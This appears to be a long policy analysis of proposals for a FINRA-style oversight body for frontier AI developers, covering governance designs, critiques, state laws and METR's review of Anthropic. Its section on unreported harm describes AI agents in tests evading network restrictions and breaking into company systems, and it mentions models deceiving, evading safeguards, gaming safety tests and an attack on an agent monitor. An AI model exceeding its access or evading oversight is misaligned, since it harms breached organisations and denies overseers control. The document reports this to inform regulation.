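Thomas published a first version in April 2026 and a much fuller design in July. In between, Google took up the idea in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) and called the body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar "Standards Body" in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Three days later Bloomberg first reported the plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Claims Journal also ran the story, as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

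Hassabis's version won praise from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also lists Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania as a supporter of the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

Thomas copies the SEC's supervision of FINRA and adds to it. Google would start by holding companies to safety plans they write themselves, and Hassabis would start with voluntary testing, so both proposals would at first resemble a voluntary code. Bessent's plan names the SEC as supervisor, but nobody has publicly explained what the SEC would do.

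| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis | Plan linked to Bessent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | All frontier developers; foreign firms must comply but can't vote | Companies that have developed a frontier model | Labs whose models reach thresholds set by the body | Unspecified |
| Supervisor | An expanded office in the Commerce Department | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal government; agency unspecified | SEC; powers unspecified |
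| Board | Independent members outnumber industry by two or three | Independent and industry members; proportions unspecified | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives; proportions unspecified | Unspecified |
| Funding | A levy on companies that supply computing power | Industry; method unspecified | Mostly industry; method unspecified | Unspecified |
| Testing | Compulsory before a model goes into use, even inside the company | Yearly audits of procedure, later of safety itself | Voluntary for up to 30 days before release, later compulsory | Unspecified |
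| Sanctions | Extra tests and monitoring from the body; suspensions and large fines from the supervisor | Unspecified | Exclusion from the US market once tests are compulsory; otherwise unspecified | Unspecified |

### Thomas's design in detail

Under the July design, a company would have to join if it maintained a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Only a handful of models now meet that threshold. The threshold measures the size of the training run rather than what the model can do, so Thomas wants a capabilities test to replace it eventually. The supervisor would make that change, because existing members could otherwise set the threshold to suit themselves. Companies that offer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would answer directly to the supervisor.

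The supervisor would grow out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already evaluates AI models. It would have more power over the body than the SEC has over FINRA, because it would approve the body's budget and could veto board candidates. It could also order the body to propose a rule on a subject it chooses by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. In the DeMarzo model, an SRO does its job because the government is ready to step in, and Thomas relies on the same kind of threat.

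Member companies would elect the industry governors. A candidate for an independent seat would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independent governors. Thomas wants independent governors whom the companies respect, but this rule would also let the companies reject anyone they expected to be tough. FINRA's industry governors vote on public governors, but they can't block a candidate whom the rest of the board supports.

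Enforcement staff would audit developers at every stage, from choosing training data to monitoring a model after release. If a company disputed a finding, the two sides would try to agree on a fix, and formal hearings would be rare. The company could appeal to the board, then the supervisor, then a federal court. Thomas's April design would have let the body suspend a model, fine the developer or bar it from the business. The July design leaves suspending released models and imposing large fines to the supervisor, which is safer constitutionally but makes the body weaker than FINRA.

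Like all three of the older systems, Thomas's design lacks a way for outsiders to challenge a decision to drop a case. The supervisor could, however, examine the body's work, presumably including cases it had closed.

### What Google, Hassabis and Bessent leave open

Google likens the FARO to existing institutions, including FINRA, the state bars and the American Medical Association, which Google describes as private bodies that write and enforce binding rules under a government veto. The American Medical Association doesn't fit that description, because doctors can choose whether to join it and it can't take away a license. The state bars fit only partly, because some have voluntary membership and the courts hold the power to punish lawyers.

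In the FARO's early years, each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire a professional auditor to check its compliance once a year. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. The auditor would work from predefined sets of documents and report to the FARO in confidence, and the developer could correct problems before the auditor finished the report. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could also keep an auditor from finding misconduct that the standard documents don't reveal. California's bar made a similar mistake with Thomas Girardi's bank records.

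The FARO would later adopt its own technical standards, and companies might have to pass audits against them. Google describes the FARO as enforcing safety measures but lists no penalties for a company that fails an audit or makes a false attestation.

Hassabis puts more weight on testing the models themselves. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to evade its safeguards. It would update the tests about every three months. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually write ones they hadn't seen, so that they couldn't train a model to pass them. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers, a power that Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) also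 emphasizes. Because of antitrust law, the body would probably need a statute to coordinate one.

Testing would become compulsory once the body had shown that its methods worked. Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide whether they worked, or by when, so the plan could stay voluntary indefinitely. The body would also set its own membership threshold, which Thomas would forbid. Hassabis mentions seats for independent experts and the open-source community, and Fortune (2026) assumes that AI companies would have some too.

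The plan linked to Bessent is the hardest to judge. According to Claims Journal, it would let technology companies and Wall Street firms help set safety standards. Banks fear AI-assisted cyberattacks, so they might push for stricter rules on that subject than AI companies would choose alone. In July, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not seen it. The administration doesn't appear to have published it since.

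The Federal Trade Commission supervises the horse-racing authority under its own statute, so Fortune is wrong to explain the choice of the SEC by calling it the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to supervise SROs. The SEC does have the most experience, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

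### Licensed competitors, specialized bodies or a government agency

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market in regulation. The government would set the results it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one but could choose which. Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper and better methods. It could also reward lenient ones, and the government would have to identify them and withdraw their licenses.

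Thomas objects that an official could check such regulators' results only by running the same tests again. He would prefer one body that either does the audits or sets rules for how auditors work. A related design gives companies protection from lawsuits if they join a certified private body and removes the protection from every member if the body loses its certificate. Members would then have a strong reason to watch one another, though a weaker one in a body with only two or three members.

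The Cato Institute also wants several private bodies, but would divide them by subject. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define "frontier model" and set minimum standards for all the bodies. Private experts would write standards, run tests and carry out audits. A federal agency would decide whether to punish a company or keep a model off the market, or would at least promptly review any such decision before it took effect.

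This arrangement would suit a model built for a single purpose, which might need approval from only one body, but frontier models are general and would probably need approval from several. The Cato Institute acknowledges that companies might look for the most lenient body and that standards could fall as a result, so it wants CAISI to set a minimum.

Others want the government to do most of the oversight. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts a self-regulatory body as one small part of a larger public system. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that enforces rules on safety testing, competition and personal data protection. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an agency like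 the one that certifies aircraft, with the power from its first day to block a model's release.

Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues in *Slippery slop* that prosecutors and courts should start with existing laws, such as those on defective products and negligence. She would add compulsory testing and independent supervision, and would consider breaking up the largest companies. Khan describes Amodei as wanting AI companies to police themselves, with an antitrust exemption so they can agree to slow down. This description omits the federal agency that Amodei supported in July.

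### Objections to copying FINRA

Critics worry most about who funds the oversight body. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three policy experts compare an industry-funded AI body to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The experts want money from outside the industry to fund decisions about what counts as safe, and industry money to fund shared testing equipment.

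Thomas replies that companies already influence AI policy through lobbying that the public can't see, and that an SRO would at least move some of this into a public process. The levy on computing power is also meant to keep any one developer from threatening to withhold its contribution. This safeguard would be weaker than it appears, because some of the largest suppliers of computing power, including Google, also build frontier models or invest in companies that do.

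Steele warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies. Thomas considers this less of a danger in AI than among small brokerages, because a company that can spend billions training a model can afford to comply. That answers the concern about cost, but a rule that costs little to follow can still exclude rivals. Under Thomas's plan, an American company could offer a foreign open-weight model only if the model was on an approved register and the company attested, under penalty, that it hadn't weakened the safeguards. Such a rule may be sensible, but American developers who sell closed models would also profit from it.

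Ramzanali and Lenhart object that an AI body would have few laws to enforce, whereas FINRA enforces laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century, as well as its own rules. Thomas agrees that Congress must pass a statute but wants it to settle the body's structure and leave the technical rules for later, since nobody can write rules now that will still fit the next generation of models. A government agency would have the same difficulty. The Council on Foreign Relations experts note that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate may mean little once a model changes.

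FINRA's own record is another reason for doubt. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC behind it. On the right, Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's set of conservative policy plans, calls FINRA ineffective and "largely impervious to reform", according to The Daily Upside. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends a FINRA-style body for AI, arguing that AI moves faster than ordinary federal rulemaking, though the same outlet had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier. Thomas adds that a new body could avoid known mistakes, for instance by giving people under investigation the right to silence that FINRA denies them. Neither reply addresses the offenders who stay in business under FINRA, though no study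 shows that a government agency would have removed more of them.

The Council on Foreign Relations experts also point out that FINRA has never had to handle findings that are national secrets. A body with early access to every frontier model would attract foreign spies, and its test results could help an attacker. Google would address this by giving the staff security clearances. The experts add that allied governments may not trust standards from a body that American companies fund, and that the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* likewise criticizes the FARO for dealing only with frontier models and their risks to security and public safety. But a body with a narrow task is easier to supervise, and Google would leave most everyday harms to existing agencies and laws.

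### Supervision, speed and the President

The Cato Institute's main objection is that a private body may lose the speed that justifies using it if it has to meet constitutional requirements. Unless officials supervise the body closely, a court may find that Congress has given government power to private people, but close supervision brings the approvals, appeals and delays of a federal agency.

Under Hassabis's timetable, the tests would be updated every quarter. If each update had to go through the SEC's ordinary procedure for FINRA rules, approval could take up to 240 days, and two more updates would fall due in the meantime. Minor FINRA changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them. Thomas's April proposal treated new benchmarks the same way, but the July design requires the supervisor to approve every new rule, because Thomas believes the nondelegation doctrine requires it. This may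 cause more delay than necessary, since in *Alpine* Judge Howell found FINRA subordinate to the SEC even though some of its changes take effect at once.

The objection is stronger when the body wants to stop a model's release. Since *Alpine*, FINRA has had to wait for the SEC before it can expel a firm through its fast-track process, and a developer could argue that losing months in a race with competitors does similar damage. Thomas leaves suspensions after release to the supervisor, but a model that failed the body's tests still couldn't be released, so the problem would remain. Unless officials reviewed the block quickly, the developer would either release a model that had failed or lose time to a decision no official had checked. The Cato Institute wants Congress to set deadlines for these reviews and to decide in advance whether a company may release a model with temporary safeguards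 while it appeals. Both steps would help, but the agency would need enough experts to meet the deadlines.

Another concern is the President's control over the supervisor. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Thomas expects any supervisor to follow the President's wishes after *Trump v. Slaughter*, and so relies on the private board for independence. The board's members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The supervisor would have to give reasons when it changed a rule, and a court could review those reasons.

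This protection creates a legal risk. The Fifth Circuit found that FINRA was under firmer control than the horse-racing authority partly because the SEC can remove FINRA's governors. If no official could remove members of the AI board, a court might decide that the government had too little control over the board. Congress could reduce the risk by letting the supervisor remove members for serious misconduct, as the SEC can at FINRA.

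### Proposed, agreed and enacted

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| The four FINRA-like bodies and their rivals | Proposed | None yet |
| Federal bills on frontier AI | Drafts or bills that Congress hasn't passed | None yet |
| White House testing framework | Under discussion with companies in August | Voluntary |
| September accord | Signed by Trump and the heads of six companies | Voluntary |
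| California and New York laws on safety frameworks and incidents | Enacted | Binding on the largest developers |
| Illinois law on independent auditors | Enacted; the audit duty has yet to begin | Will bind frontier developers |

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor to assess it. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed. The companies also promised to prevent their models from hacking into other systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Several of the companies had recently disclosed such incidents.

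Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026), but the accord's terms mostly have each company police itself. The only joint commitment is to meet regularly and agree on standards. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort, and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement.

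Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define their own oversight. The accord is a voluntary code with hired auditors, and it resembles the first stage of Google's plan without the FARO to receive the reports. However, the signatories accepted that the government might later turn the accord's four steps into law.

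The White House was also preparing a way to test frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported that in August it reviewed a draft with several companies but had no plans to publish it, and that participation would be voluntary. FINRA's rules are public, but if these standards stay unpublished, the public can't check whether a company has met them.

State laws go further. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to state officials, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. Illinois will require independent audits, and California will soon begin to designate and oversee organizations that verify AI risks. California's plan partly resembles Hadfield and Clark's proposal for licensed regulators. OpenAI has proposed basing a federal law on several of these state requirements, according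 to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. A separate draft that Anthropic had shown privately to lawmakers leaked in October. Anthropic's draft would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Critics doubt that the government could ever meet the draft's conditions for blocking a dangerous model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it.

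The dispute over state laws could still help an SRO. Thomas expects the companies to want a federal law that overrides state laws, and safety advocates to reject one without enforceable rules, so each side has something to trade. Thomas also thinks the President could begin without Congress by sponsoring a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act that protects the companies from antitrust suits, and by having federal agencies buy AI only from companies that follow the resulting standards. The September accord doesn't appear to include either measure.

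The Congress elected in November takes office on January 3, 2027. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed by then will expire, including Representative McClain's bill to transfer FINRA's powers to the SEC, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

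## Where does the comparison with AI developers hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best for detecting harm. An AI developer, like a brokerage, can do harm that its customers never notice, so an oversight body would have to inspect records instead of waiting for complaints. The comparison is weakest on the number of members, because FINRA has thousands and an AI body would have a handful, and on timing, because none of the three older systems tests a product before the public gets it.

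| Point | Nearest older system | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members | FINRA, since it regulates firms | A handful of developers instead of 3,184 firms |
| Who notices harm | FINRA | No general rule yet on which test records a developer must keep |
| Whether money can repair harm | Medical boards | The worst harm could reach people who never used the product |
| Checks before or after the act | Admission to medicine or law | A model can change soon after its test |
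| Access to evidence | None today; FINRA if Congress compelled access | The company decides what outsiders see |
| Whether the supervisor can judge the work | Medical boards | Few independent experts and no settled standard |

### Harm that customers don't report

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

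The companies' ordinary customers could not have known about any of this. A body that waited for complaints, as medical boards mostly do, would have depended on the companies or the hacked organizations to report it. FINRA's inspections are a better model, but they rely on the detailed records that brokerages must keep. An AI body would need similar rules about test logs before its inspectors could find much.

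A developer could pay a hacked company's costs, much as a brokerage repays a customer, but it couldn't compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic. In this respect AI is closer to medicine, where a settlement doesn't undo an injury. Fines are also a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a fine can't take more than the company owns. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that control over an irreversible decision means being able to prevent it.

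### Tests before release

Medical boards and courts check doctors and lawyers mainly once, before admitting them to practice. After that, nobody approves each operation or lawsuit. An AI model is a little like a newly licensed doctor, since it passes its tests and then does many tasks that no examiner watches. But a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools within weeks, much faster than a doctor changes.

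The research on brokers, doctors and lawyers mostly measures what happened after misconduct, so it offers little evidence about the central part of most AI proposals. We can't learn from it whether a private body would stop a dangerous model, or how often it would hold back a safe one. Agencies that certify aircraft or approve drugs have more relevant experience.

Testing just before release may also be too late. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before the public can use them. A developer may use an unreleased model to write code and help build the next one. Thomas's tests would cover such internal use, while Hassabis's would come only shortly before release.

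### METR's review of Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models.

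METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The access let METR correct the public record. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below double and called a higher figure plausible. METR said the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had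 already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had trouble discovering this.

But Anthropic controlled the evidence. It could decline individual requests, and it withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. It sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where redactions mattered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Congress should subpoena the full version.

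Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a serious reason for secrecy, and attackers also target evaluators. They stole a METR access key for public models in March 2026 and probed METR's systems in May, though METR (2026) believes they reached nothing sensitive.

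Still, the company under review decided what was too sensitive, and readers can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company. A supervisor with a legal right of access could settle this by reading the full report in confidence, as SEC inspectors read FINRA's closed files.

Companies may cooperate less when the subject under review is more valuable to competitors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that no redactions mattered to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

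In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public, and model architecture remains off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio, a newer evaluator of biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

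Days earlier, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

METR's terms are much better than an ordinary secrecy agreement, but Anthropic still chose the evaluator. A brokerage can't choose its FINRA examiner, and refusing a demand for information under Rule 8210 can end a broker's career. The closest parallel in the older systems is the Justice Department's proposed rule for its own lawyers, under which the department, as the accused lawyer's employer, would decide when a state bar could see non-public evidence.

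### Who can judge the tests?

Judges can assess a lawyer's conduct because they are lawyers themselves. Medical boards rely on doctors, and an AI supervisor would similarly have to rely on technical experts. But a medical board can usually find an expert who doesn't work with the accused, while many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the few companies that build them. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year and suggests borrowing developers' staff to help draft the rules. Borrowed staff would know the technology well, but they would expect to return to the companies they were helping to regulate.

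The experts also lack an agreed standard. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report safety test results, but a model may simply have learned in training to do well on the tests. Secret questions help, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. The evidence may still become harder to interpret, because it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do, as Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits, told AP (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

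METR had this difficulty at Anthropic despite its expertise and access. Its estimate from benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on its assumptions about task difficulty. Its view of what might slow progress also changed several times as it learned more.

Outsiders do better when the question is concrete. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. An investigator can also establish whether a company ran a test and reported the result honestly, even if people disagree about what it means. Such cases most resemble the work that FINRA and the lawyers' disciplinary offices already do.

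### A handful of members

If five developers funded an oversight body equally, losing one would remove a fifth of its budget and force it to cut staff or charge the others more. FINRA, by contrast, can lose a typical member with little effect on its income. Thomas's levy on computing power would reduce this dependence, and Congress would set upper and lower limits on the levy so that the industry couldn't underfund the body. But money is only part of the problem. METR takes no fees from developers, yet it couldn't have assessed Anthropic without the company's cooperation.

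Expulsion would be hard to use against a leading AI developer. Customers of an expelled brokerage can move their accounts to another firm, but expelling the developer would disrupt every business that had built products on its models, and officials might worry about losing ground to China. In June, officials imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, then lifted them within weeks. A body with few members would need penalties it could realistically impose, such as extra tests, a delayed release or a monitor inside the company.

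An AI disciplinary body would have so few members that a penalty against one would also benefit the judges' employers. If a panel suspends one of five developers, some of that developer's customers will probably move to the other four. The Supreme Court disqualified Alabama's optometrists from judging competitors because of a similar interest. FINRA can find panel members from firms with nothing to gain, but an AI body would probably need outsiders or people who had left the industry and sold their shares. It would also have few earlier cases to guide its penalties, so each penalty would be easier to dispute.

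Thomas expects rivals to want one another checked, and some evidence supports this. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that two of the main competitors had almost agreed to test each other's systems. Anthropic also searched its transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure, so one company's disclosure can lead another to look for its own problems. But a company that exposes a rival can expect the same treatment later, and companies in a small group can easily settle into leaving one another alone. Nasdaq's dealers kept quiet about the odd-eighths practice even though there were far more than five of them. Thomas also worries that AI companies with stakes in one another could vote together.

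Fear of leaks could make rival developers less useful as a check on each other. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. This would protect trade secrets, but evaluators would be less likely to notice when one company's results looked suspiciously good compared with another's.

One large advantage of a small membership is that an AI body could keep staff at every developer permanently, while FINRA can't visit every firm each year. Anthropic compares METR's new role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Bank supervision is probably a better model than FINRA for a few very large companies, although bank inspectors have legal powers that METR lacks. Inspectors who share an office with the same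 people for years may come to sympathize with them, so the body would need to rotate its staff.

### Licenses for safety staff

Licensing individuals would partly get around the problem of small numbers. A body that couldn't realistically expel a company could still bar an employee who signed a false report. Under Thomas's design, developers would name safety officers, who would form a cross-company committee with direct access to the body's board. The electric grid's SRO has a similar committee of technical experts. Officers who sign off on required tests might need a license from the body. Thomas thinks this would make them personally accountable and give them a credential they could take to another job, as well as a professional community like those lawyers and actuaries have.

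The license would matter most if it imposed a duty to the public that overrode the employer's instructions. At present, a manager may see an engineer who refuses to sign as merely difficult. A licensed engineer could reply that signing would end their career, and the manager would know that any licensed replacement faced the same risk. The duty could also require officers to report concealed results. A licensing body could enforce a rule against knowingly signing a false statement without settling the science of AI testing. A test of technical competence would be harder to design, for the reasons Cotra gives.

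Employers could undo much of this because they set pay and promotions, may grant valuable shares, and can give the signing job to someone more agreeable. A lawyer who falls out with a firm can open a solo practice, but a safety officer may have only five possible employers, all reluctant to hire someone who reported a previous employer. The ABA's model rules also excuse a junior lawyer who follows a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. Many questions about AI tests are arguable, so a similar exception could excuse safety officers for much of what they sign.

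Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the pay and promotion of the person who challenges a decision shouldn't depend on its going ahead. The supervisor, but not the public, would know who objected. They compare this to Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production and nobody may punish them for it. These protections are worth having, though in a team of six a manager can often guess who objected.

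Companies might also use licensed staff as scapegoats. The Texas Medical Board could act against Christopher Duntsch but not against the hospitals that had let him go quietly. A body that licensed AI engineers would still need power over the company and the executive who decided to release the model.

### An invented example: a hidden test result

The following case is invented, and so are the three bodies, each of which works much like its older counterpart.

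A developer's safety plan allows a new model to help with at most one in 100 dangerous requests about biology. In the first test, it helps with seven. The launch manager tells the team to call this "a setup trial". The team replaces the 20 hardest requests with easier ones and runs the test again, and the model helps with one. An engineer signs a report that mentions only the second run. The model goes on sale twelve days later, and its users notice nothing wrong.

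The FINRA-like body ran its own test of the model before release, but its questions concerned different diseases, and the model passed. Five months later, two examiners on a routine visit find two runs in the computing records. The developer reported only one, so they demand the missing results and get them. If they had asked only for a standard set of documents, as the auditors in Google's plan would, they would have received a tidy report and missed the second run. The developer settles without admitting anything, pays a fine and accepts a year of extra monitoring. Hospitals and banks now use the model, so nobody seriously proposes withdrawing it.

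The board of peers consists mostly of engineers from other developers. It has no inspectors and hears nothing for a year, until the engineer who signed the report leaves the company and confesses. The board's consulting expert immediately understands the effect of replacing the hardest requests, which took the FINRA-like body's examiners several weeks to work out. But the expert has also rerun awkward tests and knows that first runs often do contain setup errors. The board negotiates a consent order that requires the engineer to take a course in record-keeping. It has no power over the company or over the manager, who doesn't hold a license.

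The court-run system also relies mainly on complaints, but it has a reporting requirement modeled on the Massachusetts rule on bounced checks. The software that scores safety tests must report every failure to the court's disciplinary office. The office receives the first result the next morning, before the model is released. An investigator demands the team's messages, but the company claims they are privileged because its lawyers supervised the test. A judge rejects most of that claim seven weeks later, when the model is already on sale. The manager's message about "a setup trial" proves the concealment without any expert evidence on biology. The court suspends the engineer's license after two years, by which time the developer has released three newer models.

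If the manager had run the first test on a separate copy of the model, without the reporting software, the court's office would have received no warning. Examiners from the FINRA-like body might still have found the extra run in the computing records, but the court and the board of peers would have learned of it only if the engineer had reported it.
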